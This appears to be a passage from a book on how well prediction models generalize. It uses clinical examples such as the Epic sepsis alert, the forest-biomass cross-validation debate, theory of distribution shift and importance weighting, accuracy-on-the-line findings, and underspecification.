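Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had better results on a similar problem. They used two older trials with very different patients. CATIE supplied 594 people with established schizophrenia, whose average age was 41, and EUFEST, a European trial, supplied 323 people in a first episode, whose average age was 26. They fitted models to each cohort and tested them on the other, using Chekroud and colleagues' definition of remission but measuring it after three months.

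The model trained on the established patients had a balanced accuracy of 69.0 percent in nested cross-validation and 63.5 percent on the first-episode patients. The model trained on the first-episode patients scored 62.4 percent in cross-validation and 65.7 percent on the established patients. Here the held-out scores were a fair guide to performance on patients from a different continent and at a different stage of illness.

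The two studies do not show why one set of models transferred to independent data and the other did not. Coutts and colleagues followed patients for longer and had a larger main cohort. They also had a timed test of mental speed, which was among the most important predictors of remission in both cohorts. Chekroud and colleagues do not list such a test among their predictors. But Coutts and colleagues had only two cohorts, so they could test only two transfers for each outcome, compared with 20 pairs of trials in the other study.

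Success also depended on the outcome being predicted. Models for a 25 percent reduction in symptoms did not generalize at all. In *Multivariable prediction of functional outcome after first-episode psychosis*, Slot, Urquijo Castro and colleagues (2024) also used EUFEST, exchanging models between it and another cohort to predict patients' everyday functioning. Coutts and colleagues cite that study as evidence against generalization. A cohort can therefore produce a model of remission that generalizes without producing one of everyday functioning that does.

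The remission model trained on established patients was also less well calibrated on the first-episode cohort. About 68 percent of first-episode patients remitted, compared with 31 percent of established patients, so the model overestimated the risk that a first-episode patient would stay ill. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.16 to 0.23. The first-episode model had an error of 0.18 in both cohorts, but it overestimated the risk of staying ill in its own cohort and underestimated it in the other. Coutts and colleagues conclude that the models are not ready for clinical use, partly because of these systematic errors and partly because a decision curve analysis showed a benefit from the first-episode model only in a narrow range. They suggest that clinics may first have to recalibrate the models locally.

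### What happens across many models

Single studies like these could be unusual in either direction. A registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston collects prediction models for cardiovascular disease and later tests of them. In March 2017 it held 1,382 models, 58 percent of which had no published external validation. Across the published validations, the median AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.77 on the original data. About one validation in five matched or beat the model's original AUROC.

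An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so we can express a loss as a share of the excess over 0.5. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, is a loss of 20 percent. By this measure the median loss was 11 percent. It was about 4 percent when clinicians judged the new patients to be closely related to the original ones, 9 percent when related, and 17 percent when distantly related. Some of the loss probably comes from overfitting that a good internal validation would have exposed, so these figures overstate what cross-validation misses.

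The independence of the team also seems to matter. The loss was about 10 percentage points smaller when the validation appeared in the same paper as the model than when unrelated researchers reported it in another paper. Developers may know best how to apply their own model, but they may also be more willing to publish good results than bad ones. The registry's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

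For models with several external tests, the results usually differed widely. Researchers had tested one version of EuroSCORE 94 times, with AUROC values from 0.48 to 0.90. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) used 469 models from the registry to estimate that a model's AUROC typically varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A model that averages 0.70 across settings can therefore be expected to score anywhere from 0.60, which the paper calls poor, to 0.80, which is quite good.

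More validation studies do not shrink this range. If μ is the model's average AUROC over all settings and τ is the standard deviation between settings, then the uncertainty about the next setting is roughly

variance = τ² + (standard error of the estimate of μ)².

Testing the model in more hospitals reduces the second term but not τ². With only one outside test, the uncertainty is greater. Even if that test was large enough to measure performance exactly, performance in its setting and in the next one each varies around μ, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. Most of the registry's validated models have only one or two outside tests, too few to estimate how much each model's performance varies between settings. For those models, van Leeuwen and colleagues propose using the typical spread from the rest of the registry.

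Calibration tends to vary between groups of patients even more than discrimination does. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues) describes a test of one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95 percent range of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but the range for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could have seen about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

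A model's AUROC can be lower on independent data even if the model has learned nothing false. When patients are more alike, their true risks are closer together, which makes them harder for any model to rank. In a study of 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on data from clinical trials, which tend to enroll similar patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patient characteristics, it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the mix of patients.

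Recent models also vary in how well they carry over to new data. In *Saga* (2026), a model of cancer patients' medical histories predicted progression within a year with an AUROC of 0.871 in a later period and 0.856 at other medical centers. When the researchers left out one center at a time, the average AUROC was 0.849, with a standard deviation of only 0.021 between centers. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a model based on blood tests had a median AUROC of 0.740 on its internal test set and performed worse overall on two outside data sets. Its AUROC for kidney disease, one of the outcomes that transferred best, was 0.694 in one of these data sets and 0.668 in the other.

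Many researchers still don't test their models on outside data. According to *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), 45 percent of 1,063 studies had internal validation only. Fewer than 5 percent used prospective or trial data and also tested the model on data from a later period or another site.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model before anyone outside the company that made it has published a test of it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, added a model to its product that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported AUROC values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. At the hospital's alert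 threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported that the same software's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network. Its performance varied considerably even among neighboring hospitals with the same owner, so the poor result at Michigan was not simply due to an unlucky choice of hospital.

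The model's measured accuracy depended on timing as well as location. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, showed in 2024 that its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record from which the model calculates its score. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. An alert is useful only if it comes before doctors act, so validation has to exclude later predictions.

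In 2022, Epic introduced a revised version that depends less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. The original's poor results therefore do not show that the revised version performs poorly. Because local training gives each hospital a different model, good results at one hospital would not show that the revised version works at another.

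### Splits by group, time and place

Collecting data at a second hospital is slow and often impossible, but a team with one large collection can approximate an outside test by choosing which cases to hold out. A grouped split keeps cases that belong together, such as one patient's scans or one hospital's patients, in the same fold. A temporal split uses earlier cases to fit the model and later ones to test it. A spatial split holds out whole regions.

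If the collection covers several hospitals, she can leave out each in turn, training on the others and testing on that one. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls this internal-external cross-validation and recommends it over permanently reserving one hospital for testing. She can then train the final model on all the data, and the separate results show how much performance varies between hospitals. The trials in the antipsychotic study and the centers in *Saga* served as folds in the same way. Such folds still share features of the collection, such as the research team, the variables recorded and the rules for including patients.

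As with Keevers's pupils and schools, the right split depends on what will be new when people use the model. Ecologists have long disagreed about what this principle implies for maps.

In a 2020 study, Pierre Ploton and colleagues used satellite and environmental data to predict forest biomass in central Africa, meaning the mass of living trees on a given area of land. They trained and tested their model on an inventory of 11.8 million trees. With a random split, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When they instead left out whole blocks of land, or removed every training plot within a certain distance of the test plot, the model had almost no predictive power. Forest plots near each other have similar biomass, and a random split leaves nearly every test plot close to training plots from which its value can be predicted. They concluded that random splits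 had made large-scale ecological maps look far more reliable than they were.

Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues disagreed in a 2021 paper, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, drew samples from it, fitted models to the samples and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. Ordinary cross-validation came closer than spatial cross-validation. When the samples were strongly clustered, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error, but spatial cross-validation overestimated it by more. They recommend choosing test locations at random from the entire mapped area. Because the locations are chosen at random, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error without any assumption about the forest, such as whether neighboring places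 are alike.

The two sides are estimating different quantities. Let e(d) be the model's average error at places whose nearest training plot is d kilometers away, and let w(d) be the share of places at that distance among those where someone needs a prediction. The error that matters to this user is

Σ w(d) e(d),

where the sum runs over all distances. Random cross-validation takes its weights w(d) from the distances between sampled plots, which are mostly short. Spatial cross-validation puts all the weight on long distances.

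Suppose the typical error is 20 tons per hectare within 10 kilometers of a training plot and 60 tons farther away. If 90 percent of the mapped area is within 10 kilometers of a plot, the map's average error is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 tons per hectare. Spatial cross-validation with a wide exclusion zone would give 60, which is far too high for the map. But 60 is about right for someone who wants to apply the model to a neighboring country with no plots, and 24 would be far too low.

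Wadoux and colleagues are therefore right about the average accuracy of a map within a well-sampled region, and Ploton and colleagues are right about whether the model can predict biomass where nobody has measured it. The central African data fall between these two cases. The plots came from logging concessions with large unsampled areas between them, so for a map of the whole region the random split was probably too favorable and the spatial split too harsh. In 2022 Carles Milà and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the exclusion distances are chosen so that test plots are about as far from the training data as the locations on the final map are from the sampled plots.

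### Outside data from the right setting

The same reasoning applies to hospitals, though no single number measures how different two hospitals are. Sperrin and colleagues use "targeted validation" for a test that estimates how well a model performs in its intended population and setting, as opposed to a test on whatever outside data happen to be available. Their heart attack model from Manchester was also validated in Australia and New Zealand. That result would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney but offers little evidence to one in London. They also mention a review of COVID-19 models that rated 35 external validations at high risk of bias because of how the researchers had chosen their patients or data.

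Validating a model in an irrelevant setting can lead readers to reject one that is good enough for the patients it was built for, or to accept one that fails on them. Van Calster and colleagues therefore question some journals' rule that every paper presenting a new model must include an external validation. They worry that authors will search for one setting where the model does well and report only that. They also see no scientific basis for declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8.

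It is difficult to judge in advance which data are similar enough. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) gives the example of a German score that predicts whether a patient's heartbeat will return after cardiac arrest. Two European studies found poor calibration in some subgroups, although roughly the same share of patients recovered (44 and 50 percent) as in the German data. Another study, in which only 28 percent recovered, found good calibration.

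When no data from the intended setting exist, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing how the available patients differ from the intended ones, if possible with a membership model like that of Debray and colleagues. Researchers should then state what they have to assume for the result to apply in the intended setting, and they can sometimes reweight the test patients to resemble the intended ones. If a model performs about equally well at many relevant hospitals, that also gives some confidence about similar hospitals where it has not been tested. Chekroud and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem where possible by building a model inside one large health system, testing it on that system's later patients and using it only there.

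Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate a model locally before using it. Such a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, according to rules of thumb. For a score like the Korean one, where about 0.5 percent of patients die within two days, a hospital would need the records of about 20,000 emergency patients to include 100 deaths. A small hospital may need years to see that many patients, and by then its patients and treatments may have changed.

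## When the model meets a different population

A hospital might need years to collect enough outcomes of its own, but it already has other facts about its patients, such as their ages, blood pressures and how many arrive with injuries. These facts may be enough to predict how someone else's model will perform there, depending on how the hospital's patients differ from the model's original population.

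### Three kinds of shift

As before, x holds the facts about a case and y its outcome. A population is a joint distribution of the two, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the chance of an outcome given the facts, and p(x | y) is the chance of the facts given the outcome. The usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
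|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The chance of each outcome given the facts | A second hospital has older patients, but an 80-year-old with the same vital signs has the same risk at both |
| Label shift | The outcome rates | The chance of the facts given each outcome | More patients have flu in an epidemic, but flu causes the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and outcomes | Sometimes the inputs | A house sells for twice as much as an identical house did 15 years ago |

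Label shift can leave accuracy unchanged and still make a model's output much less useful. Suppose 90 percent of flu patients and 10 percent of other patients have a fever, and a model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. Its accuracy is 90 percent however common flu is. In an epidemic, when half of all patients have flu, 90 percent of its positive diagnoses are correct. In an ordinary week, when 10 percent of patients have flu, only half of its positive diagnoses are correct.

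The three kinds often occur together, and patient records without outcomes are not enough to tell them apart. If 18 percent of patients have a fever, a doctor who assumes label shift can work out that 10 percent have flu, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But 18 percent would also have a fever if nobody had flu and another infection had become more common.

### Easy, hard and unseen cases

A model's accuracy can change with the mix of cases, even if it handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a model correctly identifies the bird in 95 percent of easy photographs and 60 percent of hard ones. If 90 percent of the test photographs are easy, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. If only 30 percent of a user's photographs are easy, its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705.

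This calculation requires separate results for easy and hard cases. The total of 0.915 could also come from a model that gets every easy case right and 15 percent of the hard ones, or from one that gets about 91 percent of the easy cases right and every hard one. On the user's photographs, those two models would score 0.405 and 0.972.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the user's photographs are easy, 50 percent are hard, and 20 percent are of a kind that never appeared in the test data, such as infrared pictures taken at night. If a is the model's accuracy on the infrared pictures, its total accuracy is

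0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2a = 0.585 + 0.2a.

Because a can range from 0 to 1, the total can range from 0.585 to 0.785. Testing the model on another million daylight photographs would not narrow this range. Labeling 100 infrared pictures would make it possible to estimate a to within about 10 percentage points, and therefore the total to within about 2 percentage points.

*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large models that process both images and text, gives a reason not to skip this step and treat unseen cases as hard ones. Different samples of hard but familiar images produced nearly the same pattern of losses in performance, with correlations above 0.9, but the correlation between losses on hard images and losses on unfamiliar ones was −0.65.

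### Weighting the test cases

When the target population contains only familiar kinds of case in new proportions, an analyst can estimate a model's accuracy there from the original test set. She gives each test case a weight,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with facts x in the test population P, and q(x) is their share in the target population Q. In the bird example, each easy photograph gets a weight of 0.30/0.90, or one third, and each hard one a weight of 0.70/0.10, or 7. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.95 + 0.1 × 7 × 0.60 = 0.705, as before. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces both the definition of covariate shift and this kind of weighting to a paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000.

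To see why the method works, let L(x) be the model's average error on cases with facts x. Its error on the target population is then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] L(x) = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The last expression is an average over P, so the analyst can estimate it from the n test cases she already has:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that this estimate is unbiased for a fixed model. But the derivation requires two conditions. The relation between inputs and outcomes must be the same in both populations, because the derivation uses the same L(x) for both. Every kind of target case must also have had some chance of appearing in the test data, because the derivation divides by p(x). The infrared pictures fail the second condition because their weight would be 0.20/0. The injured patients whom the Korean researchers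 excluded from their triage data fail it too.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the same weights to cross-validation. Their estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is again a model fitted without case i. Ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, while the weighted version is almost unbiased, apart from cross-validation's usual slight pessimism. The correction also matters for choosing among models, since an unweighted score favors whichever model does best on P.

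Real cases have many features, so the analyst usually has to estimate the weights. One way is to fit a membership model, like the one Debray and colleagues used, to the inputs alone. If m(x) is its estimated probability that a case came from the target sample, and the samples contain n_P and n_Q cases, then

w(x) ≈ [m(x) / (1 − m(x))] × (n_P / n_Q).

With samples of equal size, a patient from the old hospital gets a weight of 4 if the membership model estimates an 80 percent chance that the patient came from the new one. If the membership model can tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, nearly all the patients from the old hospital get weights close to zero and a few get very large ones, so the estimate depends on those few patients.

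Even moderate weights make the accuracy estimate less precise. With 1,000 test photographs in the 90/10 mix, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points. Weighting to the 30/70 mix raises it to about 3.4 points, because the 100 hard photographs then carry 70 percent of the total weight.

An analyst without outcomes from the target population can check whether the two samples overlap, but not whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. If the user's hard photographs are harder than the hard ones in the test set, and the model gets only half of them right, its real accuracy is 0.635, but the weighted estimate is still 0.705.

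### A limit on the extra error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did without the assumption of an unchanged relation. They asked how large a classifier's error on the target population can be, given its error on the original one. Let H be the class of rules under consideration, such as all linear classifiers on a certain set of features. For every rule f in H,

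R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

where R is the share of wrong predictions. To find the divergence d(P, Q), take two rules from H and compare how often they disagree in P with how often they disagree in Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces. λ is the smallest combined error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single rule h in the class achieves. A small λ therefore means that one rule works well in both populations.

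To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest combined error. The error of f on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the share of cases in Q on which f and h* disagree. That share is at most ½ d(P, Q) larger on Q than on P, by the definition of d. On P, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*) of the cases. Adding these terms gives the bound. The published theorem also includes a term for sampling error in the estimate of d.

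The divergence can be estimated without outcomes by fitting a membership model to the inputs. If the best such model from the relevant class is right 60 percent of the time on samples of equal size, then ½ d is 0.2, and the accuracy of the bird model could fall from 0.915 to 0.715 even if λ were zero. *When not to use machine learning* (Carbone, 2022) recommends an informal version of this check, in which you shuffle the two data sets together, draw cases at random and see whether you can easily tell where each came from.

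λ, however, cannot be estimated without labeled target cases, because it includes the error of h* on the target population. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate this accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their own experiment, on Amazon reviews of different kinds of products, they took λ to be negligible. They thought that a single good classifier probably existed, since words of praise and complaint carry over from one product to another.

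*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which that assumption fails badly. We can picture it as a long street where every even-numbered house floods and no odd-numbered house does. An insurer has records only from the odd side and wants predictions for the even side. Each rule it can choose from predicts a flood for every house numbered below some threshold. The relation between number and flooding is the same for both sides, since each number belongs to one house. The divergence is tiny, because any stretch of the street has about as many odd houses as even ones. The rule that never predicts a flood is right about every house on the odd side and wrong about every house on the even side. No threshold does well on both sides, so λ is close to 1.

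They prove that without labeled target cases, an unchanged input-outcome relation and a small divergence are not enough for any learning method to guarantee success. The same is true if λ is small instead of the divergence. They also show that reweighting the training data can make the fitted model much better in one problem and much worse in another, although the available data look the same in both.

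The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the Amazon experiment, the divergence alone exceeded one half when the training reviews were about books or DVDs and the target reviews were about clothing, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The divergence still helped predict which product categories would transfer well, since more distant ones led to higher error. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found something similar for detectors of AI-written text. The harder it was for a simple classifier to tell two language models' writing apart, the better a detector trained on one model recognized text from the other (r = 0.755).

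A large divergence doesn't always mean a large loss, either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyzes models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Far from the training data, their predictions approach a constant, so their accuracy depends on how often that constant is right. This hurts accuracy when a model that predicts forest types is used on land at unfamiliar elevations. But when an income model is used on women in a data set where few women have high incomes, a constant prediction of "low income" is more accurate than the model's usual predictions. The higher accuracy would not help someone trying to find the women with high incomes.

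Other methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabeled target data from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or its agreement with other models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) calls this task highly challenging, because neural networks are black boxes and their predictions depend on the data. Existing methods are also limited because they take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased when the data distribution shifts. The paper proposes adding evidence from a separate, more broadly trained model.

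### When accuracy carries over

Even so, there is a great deal of evidence that held-out accuracy is often a very good guide to performance elsewhere, at least for comparing models.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. They took new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and again paid online workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line summarized the results well:

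new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. A slope above 1 is surprising if one believes that researchers had been tuning their models to the old test set. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly.

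In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to over 3,000 models and to larger shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on its original population against its accuracy on a new one, using a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. On many pairs of data sets, the models fell close to a line. The line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4 percent on satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it accounted for 88 percent among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54 percent among models trained from scratch.

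In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, decades-old methods and modern neural networks fell on the same line relating accuracy on the original population to accuracy on the new one. More training data from the original population moved models up the line without changing it. A developer who improves a model using only data from the original population can therefore expect it to improve on the new one too. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this regularity, because it allows any pattern inside a wide band.

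Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. They treat the inputs of each of two classes as a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centers in a random direction. For a linear classifier, if Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy).

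With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95 percent accuracy falls to about 87.5 percent, and one with 80 percent falls to about 72 percent. The result assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. In thousands of dimensions, a random shift moves the data almost not at all along the one direction the classifier uses. If the shift is along that direction, because it affects a feature the classifier relies on, the theorem no longer applies.

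The line is a well-tested bridging assumption for the populations on which Miller and colleagues measured it. Where the line is already known, a new model's accuracy on the new population can be predicted from its held-out accuracy. For example, a model with 80 percent accuracy on the original ImageNet test should have about 68.6 percent on the rebuilt one. But finding the line first requires testing other models on labeled cases from the new population.

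### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumors. Models that were 95 percent accurate on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue.

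In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that on Camelyon17, accuracy at the original hospitals can be negatively related to accuracy at a new one. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the training data. Within almost every network, further training slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was clearer among 24,000 more models they trained with a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features.

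An earlier study had reported no such trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled their ordinary models from all ten networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, the negative relation disappeared from their plot. They found a negative relation to some extent on four of five other data sets. However, the ordinary models for Camelyon17 differed little in held-out accuracy, and the wider set also contained a rising trend. The results are a reason not to choose among good models by small differences in held-out accuracy, but they do not suggest that bad models generally do better elsewhere.

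*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to destroy the positive correlation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on a different population.

A different reply concerns the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) study benchmarks meant to test whether models rely on shortcuts, features that predict the answer only in the training domain. They derive the conditions under which a change of population would reveal this, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show the line. If they are right, the line is common in published results partly because the benchmarks rarely include the shifts that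 would break it.

This is a strong objection to using those benchmarks as tests for shortcuts, but a weaker one to the line itself, because many real changes of population may be as mild as those in the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, acknowledges that benchmarks usually predict performance in use well. Nobody has a random sample of real deployments from which to calculate how often those predictions fail. A user therefore has to ask whether her own population differs in a feature the model might rely on.

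An average over a test set can also hide a subset on which the models that did better on the original data tend to do worse. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays, using four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60.

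The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new images can be positive overall but negative on most of the images, if the models with higher held-out accuracy score much higher on the rest. Suppose model B has a higher held-out accuracy than model A. On 77 percent of the new images, B scores 70 percent and A scores 71. On the other 23 percent, B scores 90 and A scores 80. Overall, B scores 74.6 percent and A scores 73.1.

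The team found the subset with an algorithm that searches for images on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. They ran the same search on other benchmarks, looking for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New test data | Images or comments | Largest subset found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
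| Tissue images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tissue images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of everyday objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports cases in which the best models in one setting were the worst in another. A search for such reversals will find more of them than a typical user would meet. But the reversals were not just noise, because the team used one group of models to choose each subset and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Some of the affected cases also form recognizable groups. For example, X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. A clinic for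 such patients that chose its model by overall accuracy could pick one of the worst.

If unfamiliar cases can be detected, a person can check them, but a more accurate model does not always make detection better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this with 56 image models and several detection methods. Reaching a basic level of accuracy generally helped with detection, but more elaborate training that raised accuracy beyond that level sometimes made detection worse.

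The "same population" is harder to define for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. By that definition, moving from multiple-choice questions to open conversation is a distribution shift even if the subject matter stays the same. The book also points out that the target population keeps changing after release, and recommends continued monitoring rather than relying on a single benchmark score.

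### Choosing a model and meeting a pass mark

The evidence for accuracy on the line mostly concerns how models compare with one another. This helps someone choose the best available model for the target population, but deciding whether to use any model at all requires knowing whether it performs well enough there.

The ImageNet results show that a test can help a developer choose between models without showing whether either is accurate enough on new photographs. The model that ranked first on the original photographs, with 82.9 percent accuracy, ranked third on the new ones. The new leader had ranked fourth, but both models had 72.2 percent accuracy on the new photographs, so a developer who chose by the old ranking would have lost almost no accuracy. However, if an application needed at least 75 percent accuracy, at least 30 of the models would have met that requirement on the original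 photographs and none would have met it on the new ones.

Changes in the candidates' order may not matter if every candidate is far above the pass mark in the target population. On Camelyon17, held-out accuracy was not enough to decide which candidate to choose or whether it was good enough.

Carbone argues that when the target cases may come from a different distribution, nobody should use a model without enough labeled cases from that setting to confirm that it works. Checking whether a model meets a pass mark often takes far fewer cases than training it. With 400 random target cases and an accuracy near 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.5 points. That is enough to show that a model that scores 67 percent misses a pass mark of 75 percent, but not enough to show whether one that scores 72 percent does.

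## Models that score alike on test data and differ elsewhere

Two models can agree on every case in the training domain, and so score the same on any test drawn from it, but disagree elsewhere, as the example of the triage score with the extra line for injured patients showed. If a share u of the target population is made up of cases that never occur in the training domain, the accuracy of two such models on that population can differ by as much as u.

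*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with an example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infectious person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections therefore grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Forecasters can estimate this rate from the early counts, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.3 fits a disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1, and also one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the model, about 3 percent of the population is infected at the peak when people stay infectious for 1 day, and about 58 percent when they stay infectious for 20.

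A forecaster who set aside random days from the early period as a test set would find the two versions equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues' fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. A wrong theory could not explain the difference, because they generated the data from the epidemic model itself. The program returned different fits depending on the value of D where it started searching.

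### When the shortcut scores higher

In the epidemic example the two versions score the same on the test, but the worse model can also score higher. Suppose a reliable feature gives the right answer 85 percent of the time everywhere, while a shortcut gives it 95 percent of the time in the training domain and 50 percent in use.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the sound feature | 85% | 85% |
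| Uses the shortcut | 95% | 50% |

A developer who chooses a model by held-out accuracy will pick the shortcut and lose 35 percentage points of accuracy when the model is used. A larger test set makes this choice more certain, because the sound feature is less likely to come out ahead by luck.

Giving the model both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the features disagree in 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5 percent of training cases. The shortcut is right in 77 percent of those cases, so the most accurate model for the training domain uses the shortcut's answer whenever the two disagree. In use, the features disagree in half of all cases, and the sound feature is right in 85 percent of those.

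A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can build a test entirely from cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In training, each task always appears with a specific irrelevant visual cue. The testers then swap the cues between tasks and count how often the robot attempts the task the cue accompanied in training instead of the one it was told to do.

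D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when the best model for the training domain has to rely on a pattern that won't hold in use. They cite a 2019 study in which Julia Winkler and colleagues examined a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The model relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was a good predictor because it reflected a doctor's judgment, but it would be missing if the model were helping to make that judgment.

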